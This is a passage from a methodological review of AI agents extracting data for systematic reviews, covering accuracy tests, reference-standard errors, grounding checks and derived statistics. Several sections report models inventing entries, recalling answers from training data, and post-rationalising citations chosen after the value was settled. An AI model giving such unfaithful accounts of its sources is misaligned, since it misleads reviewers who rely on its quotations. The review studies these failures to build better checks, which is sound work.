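The numbers were the easy part here, which looks like the opposite of what Li and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. Romanov and colleagues' expert prompt specified which two constants to look for, while a trial report may contain dozens of means and standard deviations for different arms and time points. Both results fit the idea that the hard part is working out which number belongs in the cell, rather than copying it.

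The extra entries in the troponin test support this. GPT-5.5 found 99.5% of the expected entries but also returned 2.7 others for each expected one. These extra entries were real data from the articles but did not answer the question. If they counted as false positives, only about 27% of the model's entries would be correct.

Results for subgroups pose the same problem of choosing between similar numbers. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* gives an example in which a model extracted, in a single pass, results from the lung cancer trial IPSOS for patient groups defined by a tumour marker. Of the 12 rows it should have filled in, eight contained at least one error and two were missing. This is one trial, and the developers used it to argue for their own system, but reviewers often need this sort of table.

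Accuracy tends to fall as items require more interpretation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, a benchmark from May 2026, four models extracted 22 items from each of 91 articles. Depending on the model, the answers exactly matched the reference standard for 89% to 93% of the simple categories, 47% to 63% of items of medium difficulty, and 3% to 16% of items that required clinical judgement or information from several sections. Exact matching counts differently worded answers as mismatches, which probably exaggerates the drop.

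*Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 on 536 papers and found a similar spread, with accuracy ranging from 32% to 100% depending on the item. Macnamara (2026) describes a larger test by Jansen and colleagues, in which eight models extracted hundreds of thousands of data points in less than an hour, work that would have taken a person more than 6,500 hours. Accuracy again ranged from high to low depending on the variable.

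A high score may therefore reflect an extraction form that was easy to fill in. Challener and O’Horo (2026), in *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”*, criticise a randomised crossover trial that reported perfect extraction by OpenAI's o3. The model read only the first 10,000 characters of each article and filled in seven fields, such as theme, place and a short summary, none of which explicitly required quantitative data.

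The 96% accuracy that Elicit advertises covers methods, participants and interventions, but not results. Bianchi and Vogt (2025) tested Elicit independently and concluded that a person may need to complete the extraction of interventions and their effects. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues found that Elicit and ChatGPT scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on sensitivity, positive predictive value and a combination of the two. They also found seven invented entries, 4% of the extracted data.

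It is less clear how much an agent system adds to the model inside it. Xue and colleagues tested ReviewPilot on 178 papers about epidemic models. With OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, it achieved a sensitivity of 84.1% and a positive predictive value of 74.1%, slightly better than the 83.7% and 71.4% the same model achieved with a single prompt. The difference was larger on a stricter measure, which counts an answer only if it fully matches the reference standard and comes with a quotation that exists in the paper. ReviewPilot scored 71.3% on this measure, compared with 52.8% for the single prompt.

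Although gpt-6-luna is newer than the models in the other tests, it scored lower here than many of them did, probably because of the form more than the model. All five fields required classification, such as identifying which routes of transmission or which interventions an epidemic model included, and none was a numerical result.

Xue and colleagues ran each system only once, and a single run can give a misleading score. Romanov and colleagues ran every extraction five times and found that 19.2% of the items were right in some runs and wrong in others. Kimi K2.6 scored 95.2% in one run and about 80% in each of the other four. Performance also varied by article. On one paper from 1987, Opus 4.7 got nothing right while Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%. A test on a handful of articles could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

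### Errors in the reference standard

Suppose the agent is wrong on a share *e* of the items and the reference standard on a share *r*, and that their errors are independent and never the same. They will disagree on *e* + *r* − *er* of the items, and a tester who trusts the reference standard will count every disagreement as the agent's error. If the agent is wrong on 2% of items and the reference standard on 5%, the agent will appear to be wrong on 6.9%, and even a perfect agent would appear to be wrong on 5%.

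As agents improve, a larger share of their measured error comes from the reference standard. Even a carefully made standard can be uncertain. In Cinar and colleagues' test, two reviewers independently extracted data from each paper and agreed on an average of 74% of entries, and a third person settled the rest. GPT-5.0 matched the resulting table 81.7% of the time. Some of the remaining differences may be human errors, and Cinar and colleagues suggest looking for these where the two models tested agree with each other but not with the table.

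That approach worked for Romanov and colleagues. Almost all of their models disagreed with the reference standard on certain items. When the researchers checked those items, they found that the standard contained a wrong conversion factor, a room-temperature measurement recorded as 25°C, and magnesium concentrations attached to the wrong measurements. They corrected these errors before scoring the models.

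Agreement between models is only a reason to check the source again, because models can share a misreading. In the OpenExtract test, Achterberg and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. DeepSeek and the larger Qwen model agreed with each other at 0.85 but with the two researchers at only 0.75 to 0.78, while the researchers agreed with each other at 0.93. The models may have shared a bias. The researchers had also discussed how to interpret the items and could not include all of that in the prompt.

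Correcting the reference standard only where a model disagrees with it biases the score in the model's favor. Corrections can raise the score but cannot lower it, because the tester never looks at errors that the model and the reference standard share. Checking a random sample of the agreements would help reduce this bias.

Because some items have no single right answer, Gin (2025) distinguishes invented content from legitimate differences of interpretation. Achterberg and colleagues accepted an answer if either of two researchers had given it, and counted an omission only when both had given an answer that the model missed. Under this lenient rule, DeepSeek's sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 82%.

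### Papers and reviews in the training data

Most tests use published reviews because their extraction tables already exist. Those tables and the trial reports may be in a model's training data, so the model could reproduce an answer without finding it in the paper. The researchers who tested Claude 2 and GPT-4 said they could not rule this out for their ten open-access articles.

Possible recall from training data is still a problem with newer models, whose training data is more recent. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) used eight studies from a published review of repeat knee ligament surgery in children. Romanov and colleagues took their reference standard from a review published in 2006. Their models departed from the published table where it was wrong, which is some evidence against simple recall,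 but the models could still have remembered the original articles.

Testing on ongoing reviews reduces the risk that the model has already seen the answers. When Gartlehner and colleagues ran their comparison, the finished tables did not yet exist, so Claude could not have learned them, although it might have seen some of the articles. Testers can also choose papers that appeared after the model's training data ends, or change a few numbers in a copy of the PDF. If an agent given the altered copy returns an original number, it must have got that number from somewhere other than the document.

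Tuning a system on the test papers inflates its scores in a similar way. Xue and colleagues refined ReviewPilot's prompt-design instructions using scores from the same papers on which they report its results. They acknowledge that these results do not show how well ReviewPilot would work on a new review.

### Language models as judges

Scoring thousands of entries by hand is slow, so some researchers have a language model do it. Li and colleagues gave Gemini each extracted value with the matching reference value, and Gemini labelled the extracted value correct, missing or hallucinated. They did not tell Gemini which model had produced the value, a sensible precaution because Gemini was also one of the models under test. Two people then labelled a sample of 900 fields without seeing Gemini's labels. They agreed with Gemini on 96.1% of the fields and almost perfectly with each other.

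An agreement rate of 96.1% is high enough to show that models omit a great deal, but it is less useful for measuring small differences in positive predictive value. When a model's entries are about 95% right, the judge's errors are about as common as the errors it is supposed to count. Blank entries are also easy to label, so Gemini may have been less reliable on the values the models did enter. Because Gemini was not given the articles, it could not distinguish an invented value from a real one that the reference standard had left out.

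Automatic scoring rules can be too strict or too lenient. All four models in the neuroimaging benchmark scored 0% on one item, the main performance metric of each study, because their answers had a different format from the reference standard. Cinar and colleagues' rule for free text is too lenient. It divides the number of words that two answers share by the length of the shorter answer, so an agent that returns only "2021" gets full marks when the reference answer is "Covasim (Kerr et al. 2021)".

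Human reviewers can also disagree when they have to judge for themselves whether an entry is an error. Oami and colleagues had two reviewers assess the output of three older models. The reviewers agreed about 90% to 96% of the time on background data, depending on the model, but only 76% to 87% of the time on outcome data. A difference of a few percentage points between two agents on outcome data may therefore depend on who scored them.

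## Checking each value against quoted source text

A team running an agent on new papers has no reference standard, so it can't measure the agent's accuracy, but it can check every value the agent enters against the papers. These grounding checks vary widely in strength, and "verified" may refer to any of them. The table lists five steps from weakest to strongest, using the example of the 8 deaths in the exercise arm of the hip fracture trial, for which the agent cites "8 of 96".

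| Step | Test | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | The entry has a page number and a supporting quotation | A person knows where to look |
| 2. Text match | Software finds "8 of 96" in the text of the paper | The agent did not invent or reword the quotation |
| 3. Value match | Software finds the number 8 in the quotation | The number occurs in the cited passage |
| 4. Support | A second model judges whether the quotation supports 8 deaths in the exercise arm at 12 months | A model that has seen the value accepts the quotation as evidence for it |
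| 5. Second reading | A second reader receives the page and the definition of the data item, and answers before seeing the 8 | Two readings of the same page gave the same answer |

The first three steps need only ordinary code, which costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. The last two need a second model or a person.

### Finding the quotation and the value

A raw character-by-character comparison rejects many accurate quotations, because the text stored in a PDF often differs from what a reader sees. The file may store the "fi" in "five" as a single character (a ligature), split "hospitalised" with a hyphen at the end of a line, or use a long dash as a minus sign. Some journals print the decimal point in 0.82 as a raised dot. The software therefore normalises both texts first by collapsing spaces and line breaks, rejoining split words, expanding ligatures, and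 converting dashes, decimal points and thousands separators to a single form.

Too much normalising is risky when the text is full of numbers. If the software strips all punctuation, 1.1 and 11 become identical. If it strips dashes, −0.4 becomes 0.4 and a fall looks like a rise. NFKC, a standard text conversion that expands ligatures, also turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so an 8 with a footnote mark ² becomes 82.

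Most current models can quote accurately. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 clinical questions from four practice guidelines and to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. They accepted exact matches, matches after normalising, and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. Eleven of the models attached at least one matching quotation to more than 90% of their claims. Smaller models did worse, and only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched.

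Instructing the model to quote exactly also helps software locate its quotations in the source. *TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) used a Gemma 4 model to extract facts about samples and instruments from 33 papers on neutron scattering. Software could locate 503 of 545 quotations (92%) with the first prompt, and 852 of 860 (99%) after the model was required to give a short, exact quotation for every fact. *TASCopilot* also stores the source text and its position instead of the model's transcription. It splits quotations that contain an ellipsis into separate passages, because an ellipsis in a quotation from a table can join the label of one row to a number from another.

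A value can be right even when the match fails. Two of the researchers reviewed 334 of the facts from the first prompt. The system had marked 45 of these as ambiguous, mostly because the quotation was missing or the software couldn't locate it. Of those 45 values, 32 were right. The reviewers looked at flagged facts first, so these figures don't describe the whole set.

At a larger scale, Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, extracted plant and animal traits from AI-written species descriptions and required every quotation to match the source exactly. The filter rejected 9.5% of the 10.8 million candidate cells, or 15% of those for which the model had proposed a value. In a later check of the stored records, about 10% of the quotations still did not occur word for word in the source, so repeating the match on the finished table is worthwhile.

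To match a value of 8, the software has to look for it as a standalone number, because the digit also occurs in 81 and 0.78, and it has to recognise "eight". Even then, it would accept an entry of 96 deaths supported by the quotation "8 of 96", where 96 is the total.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) compared numbers in papers written by AI research agents with the agents' own result files, and people labelled 256 of the numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did occur in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched for the number anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. Matching a value against a short quotation should work better than searching thousands of results, because a quotation contains fewer other numbers that could match. But a row of a trial's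 results table usually contains the numbers for both arms, so the check would accept a number from the wrong arm.

Requiring each value to match the source text also rejects many correct entries. The standard deviation of 0.18 in the hip fracture trial is derived and appears nowhere in the article, and "some concerns" is a judgement. EviSearch, the 133-item system for prostate cancer trials, highlights the part of the page that holds each value. The highlighted region contains every number in the entry for 73% of numeric values and some of the numbers for another 9%. The remaining 18% do not appear on the cited page, for instance because an agent calculated them.

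An entry of "not reported" has no obvious passage to quote. Ahuja and colleagues require an agent that enters "not reported" to list the pages it read and state what information those pages contain about the item.

### Tables and figures

Numerical results are often in tables, where text matching and value matching work worst. A sentence can usually be understood on its own, but the meaning of a table cell containing 8 depends on a row label such as "Deaths at 12 months" and a column header such as "Exercise (n = 96)", which may be far from the cell in the extracted text. An agent then has to either quote the number alone or piece together a quotation that fails the match. A better check would match the label, the header and the cell separately, then test whether the cell is in that row and column.

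Checking a table value against quoted source text only works if the parser has preserved the table. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark of document parsing, lists ways parsers damage tables. They can collapse two neighbouring rows into one, with both values in each cell. They can also lose the record of which columns a merged cell covers, drop units, and turn rows into columns. *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction Using The SciEx Framework* (2025) also names merged cells and nested headers as a source of misaligned data.

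The software compares the quotation and the value with the parser's text, not the original page, so it can miss parsing errors. For example, if the parser drops the empty cell in the top left corner of a results table, every header moves one column to the left. The row with the deaths still contains an 8, but the 8 is now under the wrong header, and the quotation and the value both still match. Jacobson and colleagues found a small error of this kind, in which the stored source text had a colon in place of a decimal point, although the extracted value was correct.

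The software can also fail to find an accurate quotation for a correct value. This can happen when the model reads an image of the page and the parser has lost the quoted cell.

The choice of parser makes a large difference. *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025) scores tools from 0 to 1 on how well they recover a table's structure and content. Docling, an open-source tool, scored 0.86 on one large collection of tables and 0.69 on tables from preprints. PyMuPDF, often used for simple text extraction, scored 0.27 and 0.17. Before relying on text matching, a team should open a few parsed tables from its own papers and compare them with the original PDFs.

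Neither check works for a value in a figure unless the number is printed there and the parser picks it up. A value read off a survival curve has no text to match, and in older papers the curve may be a low-resolution scan with a cut-off axis. Ahuja and colleagues instruct the agent that reconciles the extractions never to read a value from a plotted curve. If a review needs such values, someone has to read them from the image a second time.

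### Judging support and reading the page again

A quotation can be accurate and contain the right number but still leave out information a checker needs to verify the claim. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, another model received only the question, the claim and the quotations, and judged whether the quotations supported every point of the claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a word-for-word quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 98.3% and 75.6%.

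The main problem with Opus 5's quotations was that they were too short. They supported at least part of the claim in 97.7% of cases, and when the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. The claims were whole sentences with several details each, so the gap between partial and full support is probably smaller for a single data item. But a quotation such as "8 of 96" is also incomplete, because it doesn't identify the arm, the outcome or the time point. An agent should be told to quote enough text to cover each part of the item's definition.

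The judge can also be wrong. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) notes that judging support is hard even for strong models and recommends treating any single verdict as uncertain. Jacobson and colleagues used the same model to extract the values and, in a separate pass, to judge whether each stored passage supported its value. It flagged 32 of the 69 wrong values (46%) and 30 of the 224 right ones (13%).

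Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared a model's judgement with a fixed program that checks whether the words around a number identify the right result among similar ones. The program certified only 23% of the claims, and people could trace 78 of those 85 claims to the right source. The model recognised more of the traceable claims, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed numbers.

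A judge that has already seen the proposed value may be biased towards accepting it. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, planted 39 errors in a human extraction table, including wrong publication dates and swapped columns, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the table with the sources. It found two. The model is old, it had to review several long documents at once, and nobody tested it with the entries hidden, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from seeing them. Having the judge answer before it sees the proposed value removes that possible cause.

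Agreement after a second reading is the strongest of the five results, but it checks the value only against the page the second reader received. If the agent cites an abstract with an early count of deaths, the second reader will find the same count there, even if the final count is in a table four pages later.

### How EviSearch performed

EviSearch comes close to the full procedure. After the whole-document agent and the search agent have answered, a third agent decides each value, and the verifier does the second reading.

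Ahuja and colleagues tested the system on trial reports that clinicians had already annotated, and ran every configuration twice. The single-pass baseline used the same model and item definitions but extracted each batch of items in one call.

| System | Accuracy | Values with a page and quotation | Values reproduced on a second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 89.01% | None | Not tested |
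| Whole-document agent alone | 89.71% | 99.7% | Not tested |
| Search agent alone | 92.27% | 100.0% | Not tested |
| EviSearch | 91.70% | 100.0% | 98.9% |

EviSearch gave a citation for every value it entered (100.0%), which is the weakest of the five steps. The verifier reproduced 98.9% of the entered values. Accuracy covers all the items, including those EviSearch left as not reported. Claude Opus 5 compared each entry with the clinicians' and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1 for correctness and again for completeness, so the 91.70% accuracy is an average score, not the share of entries that were entirely right.

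EviSearch fell 8.3 points short of a perfect score, although the verifier reproduced all but 1.1% of its values. Most of the lost points must therefore come from items EviSearch left empty and from wrong or incomplete values that the verifier reproduced.

The 98.9% is also weaker evidence than two independent readings would be. The agents and the verifier all run on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, so they may misread a table in the same way. The verifier also appears to receive the proposed value together with the page, with an instruction to answer first. By contrast, the software withholds the other answers from the agent that compares the three extractions until that agent has finished its own. A stricter design would also withhold the proposed value from the verifier and run the verifier on a different model.

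The search agent alone scored 0.57 points higher than the full system, so this checking did not make the table more accurate. It does let a reviewer see, in the table, the evidence for each value and which values are in doubt. The full system also uses disagreements between its agents to choose items for a person to check.

Better definitions improved accuracy more. With automatically drafted definitions of the 133 items, EviSearch scored 89.91%. After three rounds of revision it scored 91.04%, and adding written notes on the table's conventions raised that to 91.70%. One of the researchers revised the definitions without seeing the clinicians' answers. The definitions also affect the check. The verifier uses the same ones as the agents, so a definition that names the wrong time point will lead both to the same wrong number.

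The test covered one disease, so the figures may not carry over to other kinds of trial or other forms.

### What to do with a value that fails

Ahuja and colleagues compared two rules for admitting values to EviSearch's table. The strict rule excludes any value that the verifier can't reproduce. Under the rule they adopted, the verifier's reading is only advice to the agent that makes the final choice, and a value the verifier can't reproduce may stay in the table, marked for review.

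| Effect of the verifier's negative readings | Exclude the value | Treat the reading as advice |
|---|---|---|
| Values dropped, as a share of all items | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Share of the dropped values that were correct | 53% | 50% |
| Items corrected | 0.26% | 0.38% |
| Items made wrong | 0.34% | 0.34% |

On a form with 133 items, the strict rule drops about 2.8 values per trial, of which about 1.5 are correct. Dropping these correct values adds omissions, which were already the most common error in several of the tests of models and people. The verifier checks only the pages it receives, so when it doesn't find a value, it can't distinguish an absent value from one it missed.

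Either rule has only a small effect on the finished table. Strict exclusion made slightly more items wrong than it corrected, while treating the reading as advice corrected slightly more than it made wrong. The paper says the second rule corrected twice as many items, but 0.38 is about one and a half times 0.26. The better reason to mark doubtful values instead of excluding them is that a reviewer can act on a doubtful value with a quotation beside it, whereas a blank looks like a result the trial never reported.

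Other systems show the same pattern. In two labelled samples from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, people could trace 57% and 72% of the claims that the program had not certified.

Excluding every value a judge flags can remove more right values than wrong ones, largely because most values are right. Suppose an agent fills in 1,000 values and 50 are wrong. A judge with the error rates that Jacobson and colleagues measured would flag 23 of the wrong values and about 127 of the 950 right ones. Excluding all the flagged values would still leave 27 wrong ones. The more accurate the agent is, the more right values are lost for each wrong one removed. Exclusion makes more sense if a person will fill in every blank from the paper anyway.

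### Whether the quotation shows where the value came from

The agent may have arrived at a value without using the passage it quotes, and found the quotation afterwards. A reader who sees the two together will probably assume that the agent took the value from the passage.

One reason for doubt is that the supporting quotations often change when an extraction is repeated. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) extracted 536 values from papers in seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences, then repeated the extraction from different user accounts with the same prompts and PDFs. The two runs agreed on 476 values (89%). The abstract says the supporting quotations matched in only 46% of cases, but the results section reports that 200 pairs of quotations matched (37%), 248 differed (46%), and in 88 cases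 at least one run gave no quotation. The abstract seems to have reported the share that differed. An agent that copied the 46% from the abstract would pass the first three steps of a grounding check.

Elicit then switched all its users to a "high-accuracy" mode, and Lagisz and colleagues ran the extraction again. 77% of the values and 10% of the quotations matched the first run. Accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 86.6% before the switch. The items covered study design and reporting, and many were yes-or-no questions. They included none of the numbers needed to calculate an effect.

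Two different quotations can both be good evidence for the same value, since a paper may describe its sample in the abstract, the methods and a table. The quotations could also vary between runs whether the agent took the value from the passage it quoted or settled on the value first and then picked a passage to go with it.

Researchers who study citations in AI-generated text have tried to separate these two possibilities. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote. A model may write from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite whichever document mentions it, which the researchers call post-rationalisation.

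Their experiment used Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to a document that did not support the answer, and asked the question again. The model now cited that document in 57% of cases when it was a relevant document the model had not cited before, and in 12% when it was a random one. They counted only cases in which the model repeated the original phrase.

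*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and counted every case. The model moved its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web text. Without the added words, it never cited those passages for the same claims. Training models to search and answer correctly did not make their citations more faithful.

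Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a weakness in both experiments. Once the phrase is in the passage, the passage contains the words of the answer, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to cite the passages. The models are also old or small, and neither experiment involved data extraction, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a current extraction agent. But the finding that a model can choose a citation by matching words still applies. This is a particular risk in trial reports, where the number 8 may appear in a dozen places.

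*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that faithfulness in this sense can't be observed from a model's inputs and outputs, and studies the model's internal computation instead. Few review teams could do that, and for most purposes they don't need to, because source fidelity depends on whether the paper reports the value for that data item, however the agent arrived at it. In EviSearch, the quotation that a reviewer sees usually comes from the verifier, so it can't show how the extracting agent found the value, but it can still be good evidence that the value is right.

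How an agent obtained a value matters more when it may have recalled the value instead of reading it in the paper. The agent might recall a well-known trial's result from a later follow-up, enter that number, and then cite the most similar passage in the paper. The test for recall described earlier, changing a number in a copy of the PDF, can reveal this. The tester has to change every occurrence of the number, because otherwise an agent that returns the original may have found it in the abstract.

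## Handling values that must be calculated or judged

Extracting only values printed verbatim in the source would lose much of the data a review needs. When the usual numbers are missing, Cochrane requires reviewers to collect confidence intervals, percentages and similar statistics and convert them. Sandercock (2024), in *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, rechecked a meta-analysis of recreational football and aerobic fitness in which 9 of the 16 trials reported standard errors. An AI agent limited to verbatim values would have to leave the standard deviation blank for all nine.

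A rule that accepts only printed values would also exclude some classifications. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (Simmons, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a study that a reviewer classifies as ecological (comparing whole populations, not individuals) although the word never appears in the article. A better rule accepts values that aren't printed but requires a record that someone else can check.

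### Derived values

For a derived value, the agent should record the printed inputs, the formula and the result. Each input needs a supporting quotation and the label the paper gives it, such as "SE" or "95% CI". The inputs then go through the same grounding checks as other printed values, and code recomputes the result to check the calculation.

Some systems leave the arithmetic to code from the start. In *AutoForest* (2026), a language model extracts the counts, or the means and standard deviations, and explains how it identified them. The system then computes the effect sizes, and users can edit any extracted value. *Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via Reinforcement Learning-Based Numeric Reasoning* (2025) gives the fixed formulas for this step. For deaths in the hip fracture trial (8 of 96 versus 14 of 98), they give a risk ratio of 0.58 (95% confidence interval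 0.26 to 1.33). But if a trial reports only a confidence interval for a mean, getting the standard deviation takes an extra step.

Suppose one arm of a trial has 50 people and a mean score of 12.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.0 to 14.0. The interval is 4.0 wide, so the standard error is 4.0 / 3.92 = 1.02, and the standard deviation is 1.02 × √50 = 7.2.

The divisor 3.92 assumes a large sample. For arms with fewer than about 60 people, Cochrane advises taking the divisor from the t distribution. With 50 people, the divisor is 4.02 and the standard deviation is 7.0. The difference has little effect on the meta-analysis, but code that uses one divisor will flag a mismatch if the agent used the other, so the record should specify which divisor the agent used.

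Rounding also leaves some uncertainty. If the investigators rounded both limits to one decimal place, the true width could be anywhere from 3.9 to 4.1, and the standard deviation (using 3.92) anywhere from 7.0 to 7.4. For walking speed in the hip fracture trial, where the interval ran from 0.78 to 0.86, the standard deviation of 0.18 could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.21.

Suppose the agent enters 1.02 as the standard deviation instead of 7.2. An inverse-variance meta-analysis weights each trial by 1 divided by the variance of its result, and each arm adds its squared standard deviation divided by its number of people to that variance. For an arm of 50 people, the correct entry adds 7.2² / 50 = 1.04, and the wrong one adds 1.02² / 50 = 0.021, about 50 times less. If the other arm is the same size and has the same mistake, the trial gets about 50 times its proper weight. Among ten trials that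 should count equally, its share would rise from 10% to 85%. If only one of two similar arms has the mistake, the trial's weight roughly doubles, because the other arm's variance is unchanged. Random-effects models, which allow for real differences between trials, reduce the distortion.

Recomputing an effect size in code can't catch a standard error entered as a standard deviation, because the code will reproduce the same wrong result. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* describes a meta-analysis in which the reviewers calculated the effect of training on squat strength as (148 − 123) / 1.7 × 0.96 = 14.1. The 1.7 kg was a standard error; the standard deviation was 7.7 kg, which gives an effect of 3.1.

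Recording each input's label makes it easier to catch standard errors mistaken for standard deviations. All nine football trials that reported standard errors labelled them clearly, but the reviewers used them as standard deviations. Only three of the nine produced effects large enough to look suspicious, at around 3. Correcting all nine lowered the pooled standardised mean difference from the published 1.46 to 0.54.

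The table gives the usual routes to a standard deviation, following Cochrane.

| What the paper reports | Calculation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one arm's mean | Standard error × √n | It is not the standard error of the difference between arms |
| 95% confidence interval of one arm's mean | Width / 3.92 × √n | The interval is symmetrical about the mean and the sample is large |
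| P value for the difference between arms | P value to t statistic, to standard error of the difference, to standard deviation | The P value is exact and the arms have similar standard deviations |
| Interquartile range | Width / 1.35 | The sample is large and roughly normal |
| Range | None recommended | |
| No measure of spread | Borrow a standard deviation from another trial | Few trials in the meta-analysis lack one |

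Code can test some of these conditions. For example, Cochrane cites a vaccine trial that reported a mean antibody level of 24 with an interval of 17 to 34. The interval extends 7 below the mean and 10 above it because the investigators worked with logarithms, so the usual formula doesn't apply.

A standard deviation borrowed from outside the trial's own report should have a separate label, such as "imputed", so that nobody mistakes it for a derived value.

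### Counts rebuilt from percentages

When a paper reports a percentage but no count, the agent should record every count that rounds to that percentage, not just the nearest one. If a paper reports that 8% of 250 people had an event, the count could be 19, 20 or 21. With 10 events in a control arm of the same size, the risk ratio could be from 1.9 to 2.1. If the paper had reported 8.0%, only 20 would fit. A whole-number percentage fits at most one count when the arm has no more than 100 people, and a percentage with one decimal place fits at most one when the arm has no more than 1,000.

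The denominator may be uncertain too. Suppose the hip fracture article had given deaths in the exercise arm only as 8.3%. No whole number of people out of the 100 randomised gives 8.3%, but 8 out of 96 does. If the article had given 8%, both denominators would fit, and the agent would need another passage to choose between them.

Arithmetic can catch some misread means. *Tools of the data detective* explains the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported mean is possible when every score is a whole number. With 25 people, a mean of 6.98 is impossible, because the nearest possible means are 174 / 25 = 6.96 and 175 / 25 = 7.00. According to *Statistical heartburn*, the test can detect impossible means reported to two decimal places when the sample is smaller than 100. An impossible mean in an extraction table could come from an error in the published paper, a misread digit or the wrong sample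 size.

### Judged values

For a judged value, the agent should record the decision rule, the passages it relied on and the reasoning that connects them. For allocation in the hip fracture trial, the rule might be "low risk" if the article states that the envelopes were sealed, opaque and numbered in sequence, and "some concerns" if it mentions only some of these. The article says only "using sealed envelopes", so the agent would record "some concerns". A reviewer who disagrees can tell whether the problem is the quotation, the rule or how the agent applied the rule.

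In *Hallucination vs interpretation*, Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025) made their models work in a similar order, first finding relevant quotations, then explaining how these bear on the question, and then answering. They also rewrote their questions repeatedly. An early version of one question asked which Kirkpatrick level a study's outcomes represented (Kirkpatrick's scale has four levels for evaluating training). The final version defined all four levels, restricted the question to outcomes measured in people, not AI systems, and specified when to answer "N/A".

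The researchers tested the method on a published scoping review (a survey of the research on a topic) about AI in medical education. The extraction table covered 187 papers and 17 questions, or 3,179 responses. GPT-4o's answers differed from the original reviewers' in 769 cases (24.2%). The researchers counted the errors among these cases and reported them as shares of all 3,179 responses.

| | GPT-4o | Original reviewers |
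|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 48 (1.51%) | 139 (4.37%) |
| Incomplete or slightly misclassified | 135 (4.25%) | 146 (4.59%) |

GPT-4o's inaccuracies were major omissions and wrong categories. The reviewers also recorded things the papers didn't report, such as extra countries or the name of a language model when the study had used none.

Agreement between GPT-4o and the reviewers depended mostly on the question. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.25 to 0.99 for questions with fixed categories. GPT-4o and the reviewers gave 97 of the 187 papers different ratings for how far AI had changed a teaching task, but recorded different titles for only four.

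Two of the researchers re-extracted the answers to five questions from 30 papers. They agreed with the original reviewers about as well as the AI had, and their agreement was low on the same questions. A low agreement score on an item that requires judgment is therefore weak evidence that the AI was wrong. However, the comparison covers only 150 responses, so it could have missed a modest difference between people and AI.

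The error rates are less certain than the agreement results. A language model, GPT-5-mini, screened the answers against the papers, but only for the 769 pairs that differed. Nobody checked the other 2,410 pairs for shared errors. If both answers were wrong in 2% of those pairs, each side would have about 48 more errors. The reviewers would then have made about twice as many errors as GPT-4o, instead of nearly three times as many.

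Other features of the test may have favoured GPT-4o. Long and colleagues kept revising the prompts until agreement with the published table stopped improving. The original reviewers never saw the revised wording, so some of their "misclassifications" may be reasonable answers to a slightly different question. The screening model came from the same company as GPT-4o, and the researchers have filed a provisional patent application for the workflow.

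Long and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to interpretation, but the 18.3% of responses they put in this group include 253 cases in which at least one answer was incomplete or slightly misclassified. Both answers were justifiable in 330 cases, about 10% of all responses. Of these, 136 concerned free-text summaries of a paper's results or implications, which can differ without contradicting each other. If the review needs a single category for each paper, its decision rule needs more detail when two answers are defensible.

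### Items the paper does not report

An agent with no value to enter should choose one of three entries, each needing its own evidence. For falls in the exercise arm of the hip fracture trial, the entries would be as follows.

| Entry | When to use it | Evidence to record |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The paper states that nobody fell | A quotation, or a table cell containing 0 with its row and column labels |
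| Not reported | The agent read the whole report and its supplements and found nothing about falls | The pages, tables and files it read, and the closest related passage |
| Not found | The agent found nothing but can't rule out that the number is there | What it searched, and what it could not open or read |

Entering zero without such a statement is the zero-assumption error that Xu and colleagues found in reviews of adverse events. A table of harms with no row for falls doesn't justify entering zero either. Cochrane notes that some investigators list only events that affected at least 5% of participants. Under that rule, up to four of the 96 people in the exercise arm could have fallen without falls appearing in the table.

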